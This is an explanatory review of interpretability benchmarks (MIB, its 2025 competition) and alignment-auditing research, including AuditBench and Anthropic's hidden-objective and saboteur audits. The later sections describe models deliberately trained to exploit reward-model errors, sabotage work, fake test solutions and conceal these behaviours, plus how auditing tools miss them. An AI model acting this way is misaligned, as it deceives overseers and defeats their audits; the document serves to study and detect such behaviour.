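The range of models is harder to widen. MIB's four ordinary language models all have public weights, and they run from GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. Only staff at the companies that make the strongest commercial models, or people those companies give access to, could test whether a method that does well on MIB also works on those models.

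## Scoring methods that locate a computation

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find causal variables. A causal variable is an intermediate value in a computation, such as the 1 that a person carries when adding 17 and 28.

### Tasks, models and entries

| Task | Example | Track | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
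| Indirect object identification | Finishing the sentence about Nick, John and the nail | Both | 10,000 |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | Both | 34,400 additions, 17,400 subtractions |
| Colour questions | Picking a brown box's colour from four choices | Both | 110 |
| ARC (AI2 Reasoning Challenge) | School science questions with four choices | Both | 2,251 easy, 1,119 hard |
| RAVEL | The country, continent or language of a city | Causal variables | 100,000 |

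Mueller and colleagues chose the first two tasks because many researchers had already studied them, and the colour and science questions because few had. A method that does well only on the familiar tasks may do so because of years of tuning on them. The colour questions include the answer in the text, so they test how a model handles the multiple-choice format rather than what it knows. The private test set has only 50 of them, so a small lead on this task is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

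The benchmark uses GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (half a billion). The circuit track also uses the small network that the researchers trained themselves, which has a known circuit.

A team enters by uploading its files to Hugging Face and pasting the link into a form on the leaderboard, which queues the entry for scoring on the private test set. A circuit file lists the model's components and connections. It either marks each one as in or out of the circuit at one of the nine permitted sizes, or gives each an importance score that covers all nine.

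Some methods select whole attention heads, some select single connections, and some select single neurons, which in MIB means single numbers in any list of activations. To compare the sizes of these selections, the organisers count each one in connections. Keeping a component counts as keeping every connection that leads out of it, and keeping 192 of a component's 768 neurons counts as keeping a quarter of each of those connections.

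### Two scores for a circuit

A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. For the sentence about Nick and John, MIB takes the logit for "John", the right answer, and subtracts the logit for "Nick". The result, *m*, measures how strongly the model prefers the right name. If *C* is a circuit, *N* the full model and ∅ the empty circuit, faithfulness is

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

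Everything outside the circuit takes its activations from the partner sentence, so in the empty circuit all activations come from that sentence. Faithfulness measures how strongly a circuit favours the right answer, on a scale where the empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. A circuit can score above 1 because the full model usually contains some components that push towards the wrong answer, and the circuit may leave them out.

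Faithfulness is a score for one circuit, but a method produces a different circuit at each size. MIB therefore plots faithfulness against circuit size and measures two areas. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, where higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a flat line at a faithfulness of 1, where 0 is best.

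Suppose the full model scores 4, the empty circuit scores 0, and two methods produce these circuits:

| Connections kept | Method A: score | Method A: faithfulness | Method B: score | Method B: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The trapezoidal rule joins the points with straight lines and adds up the areas of the strips. Each strip's area is its width times the average of its two heights:

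CPR of A = 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.825

CPR of B = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.175

For CMD, the heights are the distances from 1:

CMD of A = 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.175

CMD of B = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.275

B scores better on CPR, so it is better at finding the parts that help the model get the answer right, but A's circuits behave more like the model across all sizes, which gives it the better CMD score. B's 50% circuit prefers the right answer 1.5 times as strongly as the model does, which means it omits something the model uses. Someone investigating why the model makes mistakes would need that part and should prefer A.

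B also has the best small circuit in the table, since its 10% circuit matches the model exactly. It still scores worse on CMD because CMD covers the whole series of circuits. A researcher who needs one compact circuit would benefit from looking at the curve as well as the area.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching, which copies one activation at a time from the partner sentence, directly measures a component's effect. It is slow because each component requires a separate run, and even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of connections. Arad and colleagues list CPR scores for connection-by-connection patching on only three of the eleven pairs of model and task, probably because it takes so much computation.

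Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It runs the model on both sentences, then uses the gradient to predict how much the score would change if each activation took its value from the partner:

estimated effect = (partner activation − original activation) × gradient

If an activation is 2 in the original sentence and 5 in the partner, and the gradient is −0.3, swapping it would lower the score by an estimated 0.9. The method is called edge attribution patching when it is applied to connections.

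The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line as the activation moves from 2 to 5, but the score often doesn't, because a component may have no effect until its input passes some threshold. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the original and the partner. It takes longer but usually gives a better estimate.

The refinement cut CMD from 0.15 to 0.02 on the indirect object task in Qwen 2.5. It did not help on the hard science questions in Llama 3.1, where plain attribution patching had a CMD of 0.18 and the two versions with integrated gradients had 0.22 and 0.37.

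The choice of replacement activations mattered more. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it used activations from partner sentences and 0.29 when it used averages. Some of that gap arises because MIB also uses partner sentences to score the circuits. Methods that select connections mostly beat those that select whole components, but selecting components worked better on the colour questions in Llama 3.1, with a CPR of 1.87 compared with 1.05 for connections.

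Randomly chosen circuits in GPT-2 small had a CMD of 0.75. The trapezoidal rule gives exactly this figure if circuits do nothing at every size up to 50% and the curve then rises in a straight line to 1 for the full model. Such circuits would have a CPR of 0.25. Two component-level methods had a CPR of 0.26 on the hard science questions, so they had found almost nothing.

The same arithmetic shows that both measures may give too little weight to small circuits. If size is plotted on a linear scale, as the 0.75 suggests, circuits containing up to 1% of the model account for only a hundredth of the graph's width. A method could be excellent at finding these tiny circuits, which are the easiest for a person to study, and still score almost no higher for it.

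For the network with a known circuit, MIB uses AUROC to measure how well a method's importance scores separate the true connections from the rest. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true connection gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives about 0.5. The best version of attribution patching that Arad and colleagues list reached 0.81. The version using averages, which had done badly on CMD, came second with 0.78. These results come from one small network. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines the general problem of whether the score used to choose between circuits is higher for the better one.

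### The 2025 competition

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, ran its 2025 shared task on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two methods in the causal variable track. Eight of the nine people on the causal variable team also worked on one of the circuit entries, so the field was even smaller than these counts suggest.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, by Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, describes that circuit entry, which combined existing methods. The parallel version averages the importance scores from three kinds of attribution patching, so an error in one may cancel out. The sequential version passes a quick estimate from attribution patching to a slower method that learns which connections it can remove. The hybrid version averages all four sets of scores.

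A second team noticed that a connection could seem to help on one sample of sentences and hurt on another. It recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training data and discarded connections whose scores kept changing sign. It then kept a fixed proportion of helpful connections and filled the remaining places with the connections that had the largest effects, whether helpful or harmful. Two members of this team, Arad and Belinkov, also co-wrote the competition's official findings, but the competition used fixed scoring formulas, which left little room for favouritism. The third team scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single connections.

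These are the results for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small:

| Method | CMD (0 is best) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | Not listed |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Parallel combination | 0.02 | 2.11 |
| Hybrid combination | 0.03 | 2.43 |
| Stable connections only | 0.02 | 1.89 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 |

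CMD first improved from 0.75 to 0.03, then only from 0.03 to 0.02. Because the scores are rounded to two decimal places, the second improvement could be close to zero. CMD has hardly any room left to improve on this task and model, so it no longer distinguishes between good methods.

The gains in CPR are larger, and the hybrid combination came first. But a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 can't describe the same circuits. If the area under the curve is 2.43, the curve must lie well above 1 for much of its length, which would make CMD at least 1.43. The two columns must therefore come from different selections of connections, for example the most helpful ones for CPR and the most influential ones of either sign for CMD. This means the row doesn't describe a single circuit that is both highly faithful and very good at the task.

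Methods that worked in GPT-2 small did not always work in other models. On the same task in Qwen 2.5, the path method had a CMD of 0.57, close to the 0.72 for random choice. The team that kept only stable connections did well on most pairs but scored 0.45 on the colour questions in Llama 3.1, where plain attribution patching did better, at 0.09. None of the teams submitted circuits for the hard science questions. Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner. They did not measure how long the methods took to run, which matters for anyone using them on a larger model.

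### Swapping a variable between two inputs

In the causal variable track, the organisers first write down a simple account of how a model could do the task. For two-digit addition, the account might be that the model adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if the total is 10 or more, and then adds the tens digits. The carried digit is a causal variable, and a method has to find where the language model stores it, if at all.

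An entry must include a function that turns an activation into features and a second function that turns the features back into an activation. The second is needed because the model can only continue its computation from an ordinary activation. The entry also lists the features that supposedly hold the variable.

Suppose the original question is 13 + 25 and the partner is 17 + 28. The first needs no carry and the second does. The test runs as follows:

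1. Run the model on 17 + 28 and record the features said to hold the carried digit.
2. Run it on 13 + 25 and stop at the same place.
3. Replace those features with the recorded values and leave the others alone.
4. Turn the features back into an activation and let the model finish.

If the features hold the carried digit and nothing else, the model should answer 48, the original 38 plus a carried 10. If it still answers 38, the swap did not transfer the carried digit. If it answers 45, the sum of 17 and 28, the features contain much more than the carried digit. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model gives the answer the simple account predicts.

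### Distributed alignment search

A model may spread one variable over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) handles this by rotating the activation, which means describing the same point with different axes.

Suppose a toy model has only two neurons and the variable is their sum. The activation is (1, 3) for the original input and (5, 1) for the partner. Replacing either neuron alone would also change their difference, which might carry other information. DAS would describe each activation by its sum and difference (apart from a scaling factor), so the original becomes (4, −2) and the partner becomes (6, 4). Replacing only the sum gives (6, −2), which converts back to neuron activations of (2, 4). The sum now matches the partner's, and the difference is unchanged.

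In a real model, nobody knows the right axes in advance. DAS learns them from training pairs for which the expected answer is known. It tries a rotation, swaps the chosen coordinates, compares the model's answer with the expected one and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error. The language model's weights stay fixed. Because DAS trains on expected answers, it is a supervised method and can only look for a variable that the researcher has already thought of.

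The table shows some of the scores that Arad and colleagues list, averaged over the model's layers and the sets of partner inputs. The researchers trained a mask that selected which neurons or autoencoder features to swap.

| Variable and model | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 | 75% | 66% | 64% | 48% |
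| Country of a city, Llama 3.1 | 58% | 53% | 50% | 47% |
| Carried digit, Gemma 2 | 31% | 33% | 32% | 29% |
| Carried digit, Llama 3.1 | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |
| Position of the right choice, Llama 3.1 | 77% | 66% | 58% | 46% |

DAS generally does best, which is probably to be expected because it is trained on the same kind of swap that the test uses. But for the carried digit in Gemma 2, no method did much better than swapping the whole activation. As with countries and languages in RAVEL, either the methods failed or the model does not store the variable separately.

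### Sparse autoencoders and plain neurons

Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons, even though researchers train autoencoders because single neurons are hard to interpret. The neurons have a slight or clear lead in every row of the table. Comparing only each method's best layer changes little. In Gemma 2, the features then beat the neurons by one point for both the continent (72% to 71%) and the carried digit. Mueller and colleagues also found the features erratic, sometimes almost matching the best methods and sometimes doing as badly as the worst.

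Defenders of autoencoders can reasonably object to the comparison with DAS, because DAS needs labelled examples of a variable that someone already suspects is there. An autoencoder learns its features without labels and may reveal a concept nobody had thought to look for, a benefit that MIB does not measure. This difference doesn't explain the result of the comparison with neurons, because neurons need no labels either and the researchers selected neurons and autoencoder features in the same way.

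Another defence of autoencoders is that researchers often use the wrong features. BlackboxNLP cites a 2025 paper by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, whose title says that autoencoders "are good for steering" if researchers select the right features. Steering means changing a feature to move the model's output in a chosen direction. All three also worked on MIB, so they are unlikely to have overlooked its results. But MIB trained a mask to select the features, which makes poor selection a less convincing explanation for its results. A feature can also be useful for steering without being where the model stores a variable.

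Better autoencoders might also score higher, since the published scores cover only Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For now, someone who wants to locate a known variable has little reason to train an autoencoder first. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) strengthens the case for neurons by arguing that circuits built from them can also be small.

### Better scores from more flexible methods

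Both causal variable methods in the competition extended DAS to combine activations in ways that a rotation cannot. On RAVEL in Llama 3.1, the simpler method raised the score from 75% to 84% for continents and from 58% to 70% for countries. On the carried digit, it scored 53% and ordinary DAS scored 54%.

Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find almost any variable, including one the model does not contain. Such a method may learn to compute the continent itself instead of finding where the model stores it. The more flexible of the two entries did about as well as the simpler one, so its extra flexibility does not seem to have caused the gains on RAVEL. But even the simpler entry is more flexible than DAS. A useful control would be to train both entries on a network with random weights, which has no knowledge of continents to find. A high score there would show that the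 method was computing the continent itself.

### MIB since the competition

Researchers also run MIB's tests in their own papers, and their figures don't always match the official ones. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) compares its method with attribution patching using integrated gradients, and mostly reports CPRs between 0.95 and 1.00 for the older method. In the competition's tables, the same method scores between 1.63 and 3.20 on the indirect object task. Some of the models differ, but a gap this large probably means the paper selected connections by a different rule. A paper's CPR should therefore be compared only with the baselines in that paper, unless the team also submitted its circuits to the leaderboard.

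The calls for the 2026 BlackboxNLP workshop, scheduled for 28 October in Budapest, announce a Reproducibility Challenge rather than a second MIB competition. Teams had until the end of July to test a published interpretability result against stronger baselines, including random and trivial ones, or on other models and tasks. They could also remove parts of a method to see which ones produced the reported gain. The organisers explicitly welcomed negative results, which teams have little reason to submit to a leaderboard.

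## Scoring methods that find hidden behaviour

MIB's organisers name the task or variable in advance, so every entrant knows what to look for. A company auditing a model before release has to find out for itself whether the model flatters users, sabotages code or does nothing wrong. It needs a test of whether a method helps investigators find a problem that nobody has pointed out.

### The auditing game of 2025

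Anthropic researchers ran an early test of this kind in 2025. They trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden aim, and four teams who didn't know the aim tried to uncover it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained. It first learned from invented documents about a fake Oxford study, which listed 52 odd preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal the reason. Three of the four teams found the hidden aim behind all these habits, which was to exploit the reward model's errors.

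A person can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and expert auditors are too scarce for a large sample. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, replaced the people with AI agents that can start over any number of times. A single agent won 13% of its games. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so both figures may be too high.

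The game had only one target model, so a tool could do well just because it suited that model's secret. Sparse autoencoders helped the 2025 agents win only if the autoencoders' training data included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the agents were in effect using them as a complicated way to search those documents.

### Fifty-six models with a secret

In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released *AuditBench*, which widened the test to 14 hidden behaviours planted in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation, while others appear only in certain circumstances. One model gives Anthropic's researchers only praise and treats everyone else normally, and another slightly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

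Each model first learned one of 14 behaviours, either from example conversations or from invented documents describing an AI that behaves that way. It then went through one of two kinds of training that discouraged it from admitting the behaviour. These combinations give 56 models.

The second stage of training was necessary because many of the models would otherwise have disclosed their behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before this stage, models trained on documents did so in reply to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations in reply to about 9%. The more effective of the two kinds of second-stage training cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

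### The investigator and its tools

The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. It chats with the target, keeps a log of its hypotheses and finishes with up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A second language model, given the right answer, checks the list, and the run succeeds if any guess matches. The agent makes 16 attempts at each target with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

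The agent can always chat with the target and set its instructions. The researchers add one tool at a time and see whether the success rate rises.

| Tool | Access | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | Black-box | The agent writes the opening words of the target's reply, and the target continues from there |
| User sampling | Black-box | The target writes the user's side of a conversation, which can reveal what kind of users appeared in its training |
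| Text completion | Black-box | The target continues a piece of plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant |
| Scaffolded versions of these three | Black-box | A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the agent sees all the target's outputs |
| Petri | Black-box | An automated tester holds about 318 probing conversations with the target, and the agent can read the 50 most suspicious |
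| Honesty steering | White-box | The tool shifts the target's activations in a direction associated with honest answers |
| Prefill steering | White-box | The tool shifts the activations towards those that prefilling produces |
| Sparse autoencoder | White-box | The agent gets a filtered list of the features active on 50 standard prompts |
| Activation oracle | White-box | Another model describes the target's activations on those prompts in words |
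| Logit lens | White-box | The agent sees which words the target would predict if its computation stopped at an intermediate layer |

### Black-box tools came out ahead

With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. Another tool, honesty steering, lowered it to 22.3%.

White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models trained on documents. The target's training affected success more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned hidden behaviour from conversations and then received the more effective training against admitting it. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage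 points. A company that tested its tools only on the easiest group would therefore greatly overestimate them.

Some tools also did much better on particular targets than on average. One target expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In the easiest version of this target, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, eight with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. The autoencoder's list contained features about AI governance, which prompted the agent to ask about policy. But even on this target, scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15 runs.

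None of the white-box tools helped the agent find the hidden behaviour in the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another. This worked because the model, when asked to write a user's message, wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies.

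The design of the tools explains part of this difference. The autoencoder, the oracle and the logit lens read activations from the same 50 prompts every time, and the agent could not choose others. A behaviour that depends on who is asking may not show up in those activations. The scaffolded tools could produce 100 new inputs at a time, and the agent could suggest what to try. A fairer comparison would let the agent use the white-box tools on any conversation.

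One commenter on a copy of *AuditBench* posted to the forum LessWrong said the results meaningfully lowered their confidence in using interpretability for audits. They had expected white-box tools to have an advantage, since the researchers had trained the models to resist questioning but not inspection of their activations. Another commenter agreed that current white-box methods don't really beat black-box ones, but thought that much better methods of both kinds probably exist. The second view seems right, because *AuditBench* tests particular versions of particular tools, though a company planning an audit next month has to use tools that are already available.

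The figures above come from a corrected version of the experiment. A bug in some of the training data had taught certain models to write the user's next message. The researchers fixed the data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiment. The rate for ordinary chat had been about 37% before the correction, so the main result barely changed.

### Good evidence that the agent doesn't use

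Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by asking a language model whether the tool's output contained good evidence of the behaviour. Some tools that passed this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents underuse good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Scaffolded text completion reliably reveals some behaviours in the document-trained models that the agent found only about 15% of the time with the plain version. Much of the benefit of scaffolding comes from the helper model doing repetitive work that the agent would otherwise skip.

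Noisy tools also mislead agents. Honesty steering often made a target admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent then spent its time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat, and half of them asked about ideas from Petri that were unrelated to the planted behaviour, such as self-preservation. On the easiest group of models, Petri lowered the agent's score by 5 percentage points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

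The third reason is that evidence is easier to recognise when you already know the answer. One target fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the results that the tests expect. The autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which look like an obvious clue to anyone who knows the secret. Agents that didn't know it asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Another target grows steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

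Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw something similar when they reran the 2025 game with a newer agent. Agents that could search only the data from the model's first stage of training did better than agents that could search all the training data. The incriminating documents were in the first-stage data, but agents with access to everything mostly searched the later data because they assumed that the problem came from later training.

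A demonstration that a tool can find a known problem is therefore poor evidence that a company's auditors would find an unknown one. The people judging the demonstration already know what the problem is, as did the language model that judged the tools in isolation.

### How far to trust an activation oracle

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an activation oracle as a lightly retrained version of the model under study. The oracle takes an activation and a question, such as whether the model is following a hidden instruction, and answers in sentences, which makes it easy to use. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know, hoping that it will also be correct on questions they can't answer themselves.

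Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also made up explanations with complete confidence. When asked why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did, one oracle gave an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on the models under audit, which held a secret word and avoided revealing it. The oracles became worse at reporting that particular word. The information was still present inside them, but they had stopped putting it into their answers. An auditor who trains an oracle to specialise in the model under audit could therefore create a blind spot for what the audit is meant to find.

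According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), well-calibrated confidence scores let an auditor set aside an oracle's doubtful answers, but the auditor will still act on any answer that is confident and wrong. A better safeguard is to check the oracle's suggestion by talking to the target model, as the AuditBench agent does, because this check doesn't depend on the oracle.

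### Newer tools

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made about 600 models with known behaviours and trained a single add-on, the adapter, that causes each model to report its own behaviour. They then attached it to the AuditBench models, which they had not used to train it. The agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The corrected AuditBench results put the best black-box tool at 58.0%, so the adapter's real lead may be much smaller than six points.

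The adapter works best on behaviours that the target acquired after splitting off from the model on which the adapter was built. Its reports were right 22% and 26% of the time for two behaviours planted that way, but 8% and 10% of the time when Shenoy and colleagues planted the same behaviours in the starting model. This weakness matters for audits before release, because a developer releasing an entirely new model has to worry about both kinds of behaviour. On a replica of the 2025 game's model, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 odd preferences, up from two without it, but never the aim behind them.

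Another idea is to compare a model with an earlier version of itself, which its developer will usually have. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two ways of doing this on AuditBench. The white-box method looks for the main direction in which training changed the weights. It did much better than earlier methods on the models trained on documents, but hardly better than the baseline on those trained on conversations. The black-box method, which compares the two versions' predictions for the next word, did just as well without access to the weights.

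Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained fresh copies of Llama on the everyday answers of AuditBench's document-trained models. The copies learned the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. Under the most direct questioning, they admitted the behaviour 65% of the time on average, against 22% for the originals. Each copy's figure is the highest from several points in its training, but the result held when the researchers tried other ways of choosing the point. The gains were much smaller for models that had received the more effective training against admitting the behaviour.

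The clearest recent success for a white-box tool comes from the older game, where agents used a natural language autoencoder. In this tool, one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that let the second model rebuild the activation closely, and it needs no labelled answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with this tool and no access to the target's training data found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs. Without the tool, they succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test.

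That is an improvement, but the agent still fails more than five times in six. Anthropic calls the game a toy model and warns that the descriptions can be false. Longer training doesn't always help. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) introduces new auditing tests, including one for catching a model that makes something up without saying so. Scores on every test rose early in training, but some later fell.

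### From planted behaviours to real audits

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, credits AuditBench with letting researchers measure how reliable audits are instead of assuming it. However, those measurements come from AuditBench's own models, and there are several reasons to doubt that a real audit would succeed at the same rate.

Training a model on narrow data to plant a behaviour leaves clear traces in its activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports the argument that such models are unrealistically easy to detect and therefore make poor benchmarks. If so, the white-box results are more discouraging than they look, because the tools fell behind even with those traces to help them. A behaviour that developed gradually from millions of varied training examples could leave much more diffuse traces.

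AuditBench's models also hide their behaviour in a fairly simple way. Prasanna and colleagues point out that the models don't rely on situational awareness, meaning a model's grasp of its own circumstances. A more capable model might recognise an audit and behave well until it was over. This would probably weaken black-box tools most, because they depend on what the model does during the audit, so the ranking of tools could change.

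Allowing ten guesses is generous. An agent that ignored the target and always included flattery, self-promotion and emotional attachment in its ten would be right about three of the 14 behaviours, or 21% of the models. Honesty steering scored 22.3%, which is hardly better. The scoring also ignores wrong guesses, though in a real audit staff would have to spend time investigating each one. All 56 models have something to find, so the scoring doesn't penalise a method that flags every model, which would be useless in a real audit.

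The investigator was small, so a company might get better results. A stronger agent might make better use of noisy tools, which would narrow the tool-to-agent gap and perhaps favour the white-box tools. But AuditBench's behaviours are now public, and newer models' training data may include them. An agent that had memorised the list could name ten of the 14 every time and score 71% without examining the target. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the 2025 game with an agent that had no knowledge of the original paper.

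*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tests Anthropic's own audit procedure more directly. In January 2026, the company's researchers ran a lighter version of its usual pre-release audit on five models. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and two were harmless controls, which AuditBench lacks. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in real audits had two hours to judge the results. He classified all five models correctly.

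The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging these with thousands of others, many of which showed unrelated bad behaviour, obscured it. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so catching all three is a minimum standard for an audit, and the automated part did not meet it without human help.

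## How interpretability scores mislead

Anthropic's researchers could easily check the results of their saboteur audit because they knew which three of the five models they had corrupted. Most scores for circuits and features are less direct. For example, to measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers replace most of the model around it, and the replacement can change the result.

### When the better circuit gets the lower score

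In October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested the faithfulness score in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They compared pairs of circuits of the same size, so neither could score higher by keeping more of the model. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely its next-token probabilities matched the full model's. They measured its behaviour on 100 other prompts, usually by how often it gave the same answer as the full model, including when that answer was wrong. A pair counted as misranked if the circuit with better behaviour had the lower faithfulness score.

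The circuits came from four discovery methods, each run 30 times on each of four language tasks, including one that used sentences like the one about Mary and John.

| Discovery method | Pairs misranked | Average loss of behaviour in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork Probing, applied to connections | 13.2% | 1.96 points |
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
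| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.10 points |

A coin toss would get about half the pairs wrong, so faithfulness is informative. Most of the errors are also small. One point is a single prompt in 100, and Geng and colleagues counted gaps of any size, so another set of prompts might have reversed some of these pairs. But gaps this small often separate teams near the top of a leaderboard. Changing the formula to the difference between two logits, which MIB also uses, only lowered the error rate across all four methods from 18.0% to 16.4%.

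Geng and colleagues attribute misleading circuit scores to what they call context distortion. The parts of a circuit read activations written by other parts of the model, and the test replaces those that come from outside the circuit, so the circuit runs on inputs it would not receive in normal use. Suppose a head acts only when its input exceeds 5, and it normally gets 4 from inside the circuit and 3 from outside. If the test sets the outside contribution to zero, the head receives 4 and does nothing, although it matters in the intact model. A worse circuit that happens to work with the replaced inputs can then score higher.

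The choice of replacement activations can change which circuit ranks higher on faithfulness. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence about, for example, a war that began in 1732 by giving a later year in the same century. The comparison used edits of a circuit that other researchers had found by hand. Faithfulness scores misranked 4.4% of the pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts (resampling). They misranked 53.4% when the replacements were zeros, so choosing the lower-scoring circuit would have worked better. The wrong choices lost 25.5 points of behaviour on average.

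To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues chose 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. This reversed the error in 96 pairs, and the same repair worked on new prompts. They allowed up to 50 random attempts per pair, so luck probably accounts for some of the repairs. But in 60 pairs, restoring only about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough, which is good evidence that the altered context contributed to the errors.

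The study is limited because its test of behaviour also replaces signals, always with ones from other prompts. The Greater-Than result therefore shows that scores based on replacing signals with zeros disagree with behaviour under this resampling, but it doesn't show which circuit the intact model uses. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them.

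Readers have reason to doubt a ranking that changes with the replacement rule, and researchers can help by publishing results under at least two rules, alongside a separate test of behaviour. Using several scoring formulas is a weaker safeguard. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits on the language tasks, all three formulas in the study gave the worse circuit the better score.

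### One circuit, many scores

The same circuit's faithfulness score can depend heavily on how researchers measure it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-evaluated the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for the Mary and John sentences. It had originally scored 87%, but it scored above 100% or below 0% under other reasonable measurement choices. These included whether to replace whole heads or single connections, and whether to do so at every word or only at the positions the circuit specified.

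A circuit's score can even depend on whether researchers average the results before or after comparing the circuit with the full model. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one sentence and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100%. Scoring each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

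Which circuit counts as correct can also depend on how it is measured. In the compiled network that computes the share of letters that are "x", one connection carries only the letters' positions to an attention head. Replacing its activations with those from another input (resampling) changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input, but zeroing them breaks the computation. An earlier comparison counted this connection as part of the correct circuit, so the methods it tested, which were based on resampling, scored lower for leaving it out. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define the correct circuit and to run the methods, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

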